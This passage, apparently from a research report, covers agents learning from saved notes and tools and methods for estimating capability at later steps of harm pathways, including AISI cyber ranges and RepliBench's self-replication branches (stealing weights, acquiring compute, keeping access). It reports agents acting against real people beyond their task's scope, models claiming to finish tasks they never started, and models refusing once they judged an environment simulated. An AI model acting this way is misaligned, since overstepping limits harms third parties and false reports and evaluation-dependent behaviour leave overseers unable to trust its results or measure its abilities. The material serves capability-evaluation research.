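which is Singh and colleagues' curve with time in place of cost and a starting score of zero. For example, with a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 3 hours and $\beta = 1$, the score would be 30 after 3 hours and 48 after 12. Single tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. *EdgeBench* also found that the speed of learning had roughly doubled every three months among frontier models released since September 2025.

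*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems. Each agent worked both with its conversation and files from earlier problems and without them. The time limit was the same in both conditions, usually 30 minutes per problem. A quarter of the way into a problem, the agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. At the deadline, they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

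Much of the early lead may have come from having a working program sooner. An agent scored zero until it submitted a valid solution, and Kimi K3 submitted one 9.2 minutes earlier when it had experience. If that solution scored 70, the head start alone would add $70 \times 9.2/30 \approx 21$ points to its average over the half-hour, close to the measured gain of 21.3. Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant insights written by agents, shuffled insights or none. Relevant insights changed the first solutions and the search that followed, but didn't consistently improve the final result. Experience therefore mattered most when time was short. The problems may have been easy enough for a fresh agent to catch up within half an hour, which it could not do on a job lasting days.

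### Switching the saved state off

A rising score doesn't show that an agent's artifacts caused the rise. Asawa and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each agent with one that started afresh. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, added a second comparison. Their agents traded in simulated markets based on real price data and could revise their saved state, such as notes or skills, after each of five learning episodes. The researchers froze a copy of that state before the first episode and after each revision, and tested every copy on held-out episodes. They then calculated

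$$\text{gain} = Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{baseline}}, \qquad \text{state effect} = Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{off}}.$$

$Y_{\text{on}}$ is the agent's score with its saved state, and $Y_{\text{off}}$ is its score on the same episode with that state switched off. $Y_{\text{baseline}}$ is the score of an agent that went through the same episodes without saving anything. If an agent scores 8 with its state and 5 without it, the state accounts for 3 points. If it scores 8 with or without the state, the state contributed nothing, even if the agent scored only 5 a week earlier.

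The table shows scores for some of the ten configurations after all five episodes. Each score is the trading return minus penalties for exceeding the permitted losses or breaking other limits. In the changed markets, the researchers altered how the agent saw the market or whom it traded against.

| Configuration | Gain, similar markets | Gain, changed markets | State effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history kept in context | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 |
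| Rules drawn from single episodes | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 |
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 |

SkillOpt beat the baseline in similar markets, but switching off its skill document made almost no difference on average, so there is little reason to credit the document with the gain. SkillBoost, which Lin and colleagues developed themselves, did best on all three measures, but even its gain shrank by two-thirds in changed markets.

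One frozen SkillBoost state was run 50 times on each of two episodes to see how much the results depended on luck. It beat the baseline in 43 of the 50 runs in a similar market and lost to it in 48 of the 50 in a changed one. The failure in the changed market was therefore a consistent effect of what the agent had saved.

Agents can also lose an ability while learning something else. After three episodes of unrelated trading, SkillOpt did worse on 20.8% of paths. The baseline had saved nothing it could forget, yet it did worse on 23.6%, so many of these drops were noise. But SkillOpt's drops were larger, averaging 5.6 points compared with 3.1 for the baseline. An average over all paths would largely hide these few severe losses. When a market rule that the agents had learned was reversed, no method adapted reliably better than the baseline.

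The agents were better at producing good revisions than at recognising them. With four candidate revisions instead of one, the best candidate was stronger, but the gap between it and the one the agent kept was wider, and performance in changed markets fell. The agents' own validation tests agreed with the held-out results only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting a revision cut the share of harmful changes from 12.4% to 6.2%, but made the agents miss an improvement in 16.5% of cases.

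*PAST-Bench* applies a similar on/off comparison to personal assistants, over 204 episodes that test memory and the reuse of procedures, among other things.

### The order and choice of tasks

Lin and colleagues also gave agents the same five learning episodes in different orders. SkillOpt gained 5.6 points in the original order and lost 3.9 in the reverse order. SkillBoost lost 0.2 points in the original order and gained 5.9 in the reverse. Early lessons affect which later ones an agent accepts, so two lineages of the same model can end up with very different scores. This is a reason for caution about the NetHack results, which come from a single lineage per model. However, order may matter less over 20 rounds of complete games than over five short episodes with three decisions each.

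Improvement also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences built so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with sequences that offered no such guarantee. In the sequences built for reuse, agents learned clearly better with some memory systems than with others. In the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field.

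Twenty rounds of the same board game are close to the best case for learning from experience, because every lesson is about a game the agent will play again. The billing agent has nearly the same advantage while it moves records for one branch after another. It would lose much of that advantage if its next job were planning a conference.

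## Which improvements still require new weights?

The billing agent's developer could retrain the model on records of past migrations instead of relying on the agent to learn as it works. People disagree about how much an agent can improve through tools and memory before further gains require new weights.

### The arguments about a ceiling

The argument for a low ceiling on gains without new weights is that a frozen model never absorbs what it learns. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current AI systems to people with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation but can't form lasting memories. Text in the context can act like a temporary change to the weights, but the effect ends when the text is gone. The model therefore has to reread what it has learned, and its context window limits how much it can reread at once. It also has to rely on its original abilities to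 decide what to write down and whether a note is right.

There are three reasons to think an agent could improve a great deal without new weights. It can store any amount of information outside the model. Its tools can do things that the model can't, as the self-written chess engines and scheduling programs showed. And a model that reasons well enough should be able to follow any procedure it can read, so a good manual could replace training.

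An agent whose model is frozen does not have to reread everything it has stored. It can run a program without reading the code, and it can search its records for the part it needs. According to Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, a method that kept the history in an external log and retrieved only relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens on ARC-AGI-3 than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores. But unlimited storage is not enough, because the agent still has to find the right record. Ke and colleagues also found that agents get worse at old tasks as their collection of tools and skills grows.

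### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, to compare memory with training. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The agents worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, always with a new grid and sometimes after a long gap.

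An agent could ask for worked examples or submit answers. Each example and each wrong answer cost one unit from a budget of 16, and failing a puzzle cost all 16. The researchers then froze each agent and gave it two tests: 100 new grids for the familiar rules, and 100 puzzles with rules it had never seen. They measured what the agent had learned by

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0},$$

where $U$ is the average share of the budget that the agent used and $U_0$ is the share used by a copy that kept nothing from earlier puzzles.

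The model GLM-5.3 Flash, working in the Prime Agent scaffold, wrote down a rule for each of the 25 kinds of puzzle. But the scaffold showed it only six notes at the start of each puzzle, and selected them before the puzzle appeared. GLM returned 154 times to a puzzle for which it had a stored rule, and the rule was among the six notes only 40 times. It solved all 40 of those puzzles, using 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it solved 108 and used 23.7%, about the same as with no memory.

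Over three runs, GLM's notes reduced the share of its budget that it used on familiar rules by 25%. When researchers told it to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples and save it for next time, GLM used 4.6% of its budget on familiar rules, 74% less than the 17.7% used by the copy that kept nothing. So GLM had judged badly what was worth keeping, but instructions were enough to correct this.

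The programs saved only 7% on unseen rules, which could be chance, while GLM's ordinary notes saved 8% over three runs, a small but measurable gain. Results were similar on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where a scaffold that automatically kept tested programs saved Kimi K3.1 Pro 92% on familiar rules and nothing on unseen ones.

The puzzle rules share many small building blocks, so an agent that collected these might do better on new puzzles. When Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to build such a collection, it wrote 75 functions, but only one was useful to more than one program. They then gave it 131 functions that had been used to build the familiar rules. GLM could read these functions but used them on fewer than one puzzle in ten, and again saved nothing measurable. The functions also couldn't replace the worked examples, which accounted for about 70% of GLM's costs on unseen puzzles.

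### Training a small model with a stronger one's guidance

Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, made no measurable savings by using its own notes. It had trouble even with notes that GLM wrote for it. In the last 50 puzzles of one such run, Qwen opened a stored program 30 times. The program would have given the right answer in 27 of these cases, but Qwen solved only 17.

Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen to imitate GLM, using a method called DAgger. Qwen attempted the puzzles, and GLM wrote what it would have done at each of about 21,000 moments in those attempts. These replies became Qwen's training data. After training, Qwen solved 49.0% of unseen puzzles, up from 19.2%.

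A single model that learned from two users at once, each with a different set of 25 rules, did better still. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it solved 62% of unseen puzzles, up from about 18%. This fits the 40% saving that Lenton and colleagues report for two users. The model trained with one user spent about 19% of its budget on each puzzle it solved. At that rate, a model that solved 62% would use about 50% of its budget overall, or 41% less than the untrained model.

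Part of the improvement came from learning to use the scaffold. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in Prime Agent but 31 in a simple loop with no tools, largely because it often failed to write an action the scaffold could parse. Removing this handicap would account for 13 points, or about 40% of the gain with one user and 30% of the gain with two.

Learning to use the scaffold may have contributed more than that, because a scaffold also helps models that use it well. GLM solved about 78% of the unseen puzzles in the simple loop and 96% in Prime Agent, even with its memory wiped before each puzzle. Some of Qwen's gain also came from advice that GLM had read while teaching it. Before training, Qwen solved 13 to 26 puzzles per test without that advice and 22 to 33 with it in the prompt. After training, it solved 47 to 52. Lenton and colleagues conclude that training also taught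 Qwen something about the puzzles themselves. Running the trained model in the simple loop would help show how much.

The researchers also tried giving Qwen, as text, what GLM had learned, by putting all 71 of GLM's saved files (about 89,000 tokens) into every prompt. This saved 64% on familiar rules, about as much as training (57%). On unseen rules it saved 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero, while training saved 29%.

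This comparison somewhat favours training, because the files contained mostly finished programs and examples, while the training data included GLM's reasoning at every step. That data came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times the size of Qwen's context window. The context limit therefore matters here, though it made little difference for familiar rules.

Training cost only about $1,250 with one user, including GLM's replies, but it depended on a stronger model. When the researchers trained Qwen only on the outcomes of its own attempts, its progress stalled after a few early successes. An agent working alone on an unfamiliar job might have no stronger model to learn from.

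### New domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways to update a model as its work changes. It distinguishes between changes in space, where the model enters a new domain, and changes in time, where the task stays the same but the world changes. For the billing agent, planning a conference would be a change in space, and a branch office adopting a new date format would be a change in time.

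The researchers tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off. Two changed only text: ACE, a playbook method, and GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt after examining mistakes. Four trained the weights, and two compressed context into small or temporary additions to the network.

In the test of new domains, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. GEPA raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its own earlier answers, was the most stable method. It was the only one to finish at or above its starting score in all three domains.

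Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers used monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn new facts without losing those that were still true. With self-distillation, the F1 score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning made smaller gains on the new facts, but it was the only weight-training method that didn't improve on one kind of fact at the expense of the other.

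Another test was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report gives only a weak signal, so the model has to combine signals from many reports. Self-distillation eventually raised accuracy on future years from near 50% to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and reinforcement learning all lowered it.

The last test used chains of linked Gmail tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's records raised its success from zero to 40.0%. The two gains can't be compared directly because the models are too different.

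The researchers conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, and that changing the prompt alone is not enough for most of them. Part of the forgetting may come from the experiment's setup, because each text method carried a single prompt or playbook from one subject to the next. A working agent could keep separate files for finance and biology. The share-price test is better evidence for training, since separate files wouldn't have made the weak pattern easier to find by prompting. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models or reasoning models might behave differently.

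### Better weights also make better use of notes

More capable models can learn much more from a new environment while their weights stay fixed. On ARC-AGI-3 games that the foundation keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models could often see what an action did but failed to work out the general rule, and they sometimes beat a level without learning the game.

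In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% on these games, with a scaffold that let it carry notes forward. The scaffold may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the new weights, which made the model better at working out the rules of unfamiliar games.

The scaffold can make a large difference too. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. Engineers designed that system, so the agent can't be credited with all of the gain. The two results suggest that the gains from retraining and from better scaffolds add to each other, so a limit found with one frozen model may not apply to its successor.

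### Measuring a gain in training computation

It would help to know how much retraining a set of tools or notes is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain score with some enhancement, such as a calculator. If a model without the enhancement would need $C'$ to reach the same score, then

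$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could call tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's computation to match it, so the CEG is above 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation.

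Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Several of these, including Toolformer, involved some fine-tuning. Among those that did not change the weights, adding worked examples to the prompt had a CEG above 26 on one language benchmark, and asking the model to reason step by step had a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks. An agent scaffold had a CEG above 10 on a programming benchmark, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

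These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so a gain that once came from the prompt now comes partly from the weights. Comparable estimates don't seem to exist for agents that write their own tools and notes.

A CEG of 20 also doesn't mean that an enhancement is as useful overall as 20 times more training. A calculator helps only with calculations, while more training tends to improve performance on many tasks. For private facts, such as how the Leeds branch writes its dates, $C'$ doesn't exist, so the CEG is undefined.

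### Which gains need retraining?

Perception is the hardest case to judge. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) describes a network that treats puzzle grids as images. It has only 18 million weights, learned from ARC puzzles alone, and trains further on each new puzzle before answering. It scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Training can teach a network to recognise such patterns, but GLM solved most of its unseen puzzles by reading the grids as text, though it was allowed several attempts at each. An agent might also be able to train a small network like this and use it as a tool, which would give it new weights without changing its own model.

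The table summarises the evidence for each kind of gain.

| Kind of gain | Evidence that a frozen model can make it | Evidence of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an environment | Strong. Claude models learned an unfamiliar database from their own notes, and general training can't supply private facts. | Notes go out of date. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, GEPA's new facts came at the expense of old ones. |
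| Procedures | Strong for capable models. GLM saved 74% on familiar puzzles once it had instructions on what to keep. | Qwen3.5-9B had the same instructions and saved nothing measurable, according to Lenton and colleagues. |
| Exact computation | Strong. Agents have written chess engines and scheduling programs that calculate far better than a model can by reasoning in text. | The model still has to describe the problem correctly and notice when a program is wrong. |
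| Perception | Indirect. Tools or text can sometimes replace visual ability. | Training taught a small network to solve puzzles as images. Direct comparisons with notes and tools are lacking. |
| New concepts | Mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games while playing, but models often transfer only part of what they learn. | Saved notes and programs helped little with unseen puzzle rules, while training raised Qwen3.5-9B's success from 19.2% to 49.0%. |

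## How can an assessment measure capability at the later steps of a harm pathway?

Suppose a harm pathway has five steps and an evaluator tests a fresh agent on each one separately. The agent succeeds with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented numbers). If it has one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the pathway appears to be

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0063,$$

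or about 0.6%. But an agent that had worked through the first three steps might reach the fourth with tools and notes that a fresh agent lacks. If these raised its chances at the last two steps to 0.5 and 0.4, the result would be 6.3%, ten times as high. A misleading note could also cut those chances to 0.1 and 0.05, and the result would then be less than 0.2%.

If the agent gains these abilities in only half of its runs, its average chance of completing all five steps is midway between 0.6% and 6.3%, or about 3.5%. An evaluator who averages the rates for each step first would get 35% for step 4 and 25% for step 5, and multiplying all five averages would give only 2.8%. This estimate is too low because it uses the wrong rate for step 5. Runs in which the agent has gained these abilities are more likely to pass step 4, so they make up 71% of the runs that reach step 5. This makes the average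 success rate at step 5 31%, not 25%.

Write $A_i$ for passing step $i$. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\ldots,A_4).$$

Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only when each rate is measured on agents in the state that successful runs are in when they reach that step, including their tools, mistaken notes and remaining budget. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden factor makes all the steps of a run succeed or fail together. If the factor is favourable in 10% of runs, each step has a 10% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1%, but the true chance of passing both is 10%.

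Evaluators have six main ways to estimate the later rates, and they don't all err in the same direction.

### A full-length run scored by milestones

The most direct method is to simulate the whole pathway, start the agent at the beginning and record which milestones it reaches. The agent then arrives at each step with what it gathered earlier, so the success rate measured at each step is already conditional on the steps before it.

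Data on later steps can become scarce quickly, as a harmless example shows. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) had three models control a simulated robot through hospital chores such as counting surgical instruments. Each chore has five scored parts, and each part depends on what the robot did before. All of the first 15 runs passed the first part, 8 passed the second, 4 passed the third, and 2 passed the fourth and fifth. Among runs that passed the fourth part, the success rate on the fifth was therefore 100%, but that figure is based on only two runs.

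The runs also revealed a failure that separate tests could miss. In one chore, a card in the first picture named the forceps that the surgeon wanted to keep, and in the second part the robot had to take the other pair. The scaffold removed old pictures from the context, so a model could remember the card's instruction only by writing it down. Three of the six runs that reached the second part failed it, and in two of those three the robot took the pair it should have left. A test that began at the second part and restated the instruction would not have required the model to remember it.

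Full-length runs are expensive, partly because they require safety precautions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people beyond the scope of their task. The agents had internet access to give them the same tools as an attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work about a month and a half later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Tighter controls make the test safer but may lower an agent's score if they block something useful it would have found online.

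Evaluators can save money by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that learns from past runs to predict success or failure from the first part of a new one. Stopping early is risky when the purpose is to detect late improvement, because a predictor trained on agents that rarely recovered from a slow start would stop the runs in which a new agent might build a useful tool and catch up.

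If a run ends too soon, the method underestimates what the agent could do. An early obstacle can also completely hide the agent's ability at later steps. But a simulation that is easier than the real world leads to an overestimate.

### Results from AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack or defence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents an attack on a small company network, with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The evaluators count how many steps an agent completes within a fixed number of tokens. When the context window fills, the scaffold compacts the history.

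*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at equal budgets. The table adds results from AISI's later tests.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
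| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The results for Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The results in the last two rows come from AISI's joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In a long chain, a small improvement at each step can make the agent finish much more often. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had only one attempt at each, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to solve the range in 3 of 10 runs, and about 98.4% to solve it in 6 of 10. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can try again, so these rates are only a rough guide, but a script that removes a few routine mistakes could plausibly make this much difference.

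AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part and never completed the range, so AISI could not tell how good it was at the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The first version had solved The Last Ones three times, and with so few runs the increase could be chance.

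Both ranges lack active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The Last Ones also contains a planted route to the goal. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

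AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team monitored the simulated network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The size of that head start affects how to interpret the result, because a run that starts partway along a pathway does not test every step.

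### Learning or longer effort?

Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to 16 when given ten times as many tokens, but this doesn't show that the agent learned anything. With more tokens, it can try more approaches where it is stuck. It also keeps the progress it has already made in the network, which isn't an improvement in the agent. It may also have learned facts about the network and written tools, which do count as improvement. A graph of steps against tokens combines all of these effects.

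According to Constantin, AISI reported that the agents in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This is good evidence that agents make tools during a realistic multi-step task, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped. To measure that, AISI would have to restart the same agent at the same point without its tools, give it the same remaining budget, and see whether it did worse.

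A range also can't measure further gains in an agent's success rate once the agent solves it every time. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 12 out of 12, so extra experience could show up only as a faster or cheaper solution. Zero Energy took AISI five months to design, build and secure, but these models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on software, mathematics, medicine and other subjects with much larger token budgets than usual. Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens. Dividing the budget among several independent attempts helped least on tasks where changes to the environment persist. A single long run therefore seems to build up something useful, though this could be the changed files rather than anything the agent has learned. The researchers recommend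 reporting capability as a function of the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test understates what the model could achieve.

### Starting at a later step

An evaluator can use less computation by building the situation at step 4 by hand and starting the agent there. The evaluator can then run step 4 as often as necessary, even if no agent has ever got that far. This method takes more of experts' time, because they have to decide what the environment would look like and what the agent would know.

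Phuong and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method in 2024. To study self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread and sustain itself, they divided tasks into ordered milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. In one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The researchers calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in a single attempt.

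Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record to find out how many attempts it could cover. An agent can fail 40 times even if its success rate is above zero. If it had an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, all 40 runs would fail 2.5% of the time, since $(1 - 0.088)^{40} \approx 0.025$. With an 8.8% chance at each, it would pass four milestones in a row only about once in 16,600 attempts.

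The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts, because the agent needs just four successes, which need not be consecutive. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

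Even the limit of 10 assumes that no attempt is more likely to succeed than the prepared runs were, whatever the agent has done before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that one way this assumption can fail is if the agent improves across attempts. An agent that keeps its artifacts may both keep its place and do better on its next attempt. The calculation doesn't cover agents that learn or that find a route outside the expected milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rate in complete runs.

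Prepared states can also make an agent look worse because they are unfamiliar. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models software tasks in two forms, starting either from the original project or from work that another agent had submitted as complete although it still failed some hidden tests. On tasks that involved changing code, the median unfinished project already passed 98.4% of the tests. The models still scored 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from the unfinished work.

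The agents tended to accept the changes they inherited. In 59% to 88% of their failed runs on these code tasks, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one case, an agent looked at the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted the project without changing any files. The same agent had passed all 11 of the failing tests when it worked from a clean start.

This experiment tested starting late under unfavourable conditions. The researchers selected work that looked finished but contained errors, and gave the agent no notes from its predecessor. An agent should find it easier to continue from a state in which the first three steps had succeeded. But the models' ranking on the code tasks also changed, so an evaluator can't correct for the late start by adding the same amount to every score.

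*SWE-Residual* also describes how to save realistic states. For a code project, the researchers stored every change to the files. For a whole machine, they recorded the commands, replayed them in a fresh copy and saved the result, including running programs. They then checked that the original tests still failed. An evaluator can use the same methods to save states that the tested agent reached by itself, and should include the agent's notes and tools.

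A state that experts have tidied up can produce the opposite error. It may include facts that the agent would have missed, as with the card in the hospital test, or leave out damage from earlier steps. Jena and colleagues cite robotics research in which skills that worked from clean starting points often stalled when the robot had to continue from an earlier skill's result. A prepared start can make the estimate too high or too low, and the evaluator needs some runs in which the agent reached the same step itself to find out which.

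### Testing the parts separately

Another approach is to list the abilities that a pathway requires and test each one separately. RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, does this for autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to make and run copies of itself outside human control. It uses a form of fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an event that engineers want to prevent to the conditions that would all have to hold for it to happen. The four main branches are obtaining the model's weights, running them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access over time. According to its abstract, *RepliBench* contains 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models.

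The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. This is a generous standard, since a model meets the 50% mark with only a 6.7% chance on each independent attempt. If a pathway needed four abilities at that level, a single pass through all four would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each step and no loss of progress, the chance would be $0.5^4 = 6.25\%$. The same test results are compatible with both figures, which differ because of how much progress the agent loses when it fails and whether it can try again.

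AISI's *RepliBench* argues that a model that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but doesn't claim that passing them all would prove that it can. Both positions are reasonable if the agent's capabilities stay the same. If the agent can improve, failure is weaker evidence of inability. A fresh agent might fail a test of keeping access to a machine but pass it after days of working on that machine. To show inability, an evaluator would have to repeat the failed tests after giving the agent the artifacts it could have gathered by that stage.

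In the RepliBench runs, models also failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. Some reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. These behaviours make a dangerous capability look weaker than it is, and an evaluator who reads only the scores will miss them.

Separate tests also do not measure whether an agent can complete the steps in sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempt a complete sequence in a single run without human help. The final milestones are locating a model's weights, copying them and getting the copy to answer requests. The test connects steps that RepliBench had tested separately. However, the Claude and GPT agents copied an open model from the machine they were running on. They did not copy their own weights, which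 their developers keep on guarded servers, so the test left out one of the hardest parts of the pathway for a commercial model.

### Giving the agent what it might have built

An evaluator can test how much artifacts such as tools and notes add to an agent's capability by giving them to the agent at the start. Experts can write the artifacts that a longer run might have produced, or the evaluator can take them from earlier runs of the same model.

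Expert-made artifacts can help estimate the upper range of an agent's capability. In SkillsBench, human-curated skills raised scores on many tasks while skills that agents wrote in advance did not, so an agent may score higher with expert help than it could alone. But even good experts may miss a strategy that suits the model, or leave out a small fact about the environment that would have changed the result. An agent may also ignore tools it didn't make, or use them badly. A low score with expert tools therefore doesn't rule out danger, though a high score means the agent could be dangerous if it obtained equally good tools.

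Inherited artifacts are more realistic because the model made them. The evaluator runs a lineage through several copies of the pathway, then gives the accumulated inventory to a new player. Each copy should have different names, passwords and layouts. Otherwise, the notes could contain the answers to later steps, and the test would measure what an agent can do the second time it attacks the same target.

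An estimate made after five earlier attempts may be what an assessor wants if the AI could try repeatedly, or if many copies of an agent could share a memory. For a single first attempt, the estimate is too high, because the agent would have less experience than those five attempts provide. If the evaluator removes every fact about the environment, the estimate may be too low, because an agent near the end of a real run would know the network it was in.

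Two lineages of the same model can develop very differently, so testing one lineage's inventory 50 times doesn't show what the model usually builds. Testing inventories from ten lineages five times each gives a better picture with the same number of tests, though producing ten inventories takes more resources.

### Testing saved checkpoints on held-out tasks

An evaluator can also track how an agent changes during a long run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's artifacts, at times chosen in advance. New agents then attempt the same held-out tasks with each copy. Singh and colleagues used this method for board games. Comparing matched runs with and without the saved artifacts shows how much of the score depends on them.

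For a harm pathway, the held-out tasks should resemble the later steps but use different details. If step 4 involves understanding an unfamiliar system, every checkpoint is tested on the same new systems with the same token budget. A rising score then can't come from progress already made in the original environment, because the saved artifacts don't include that progress.

Of the six methods, this one best separates learning from longer effort, but it usually underestimates the agent's ability at the real step because it discards useful local facts and any advantage held in the agent's context window but not in its files. It may overestimate that ability if the held-out tasks are simpler or more orderly than the pathway.

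The tests are short, but the evaluator needs many of them. With $n$ independent runs and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

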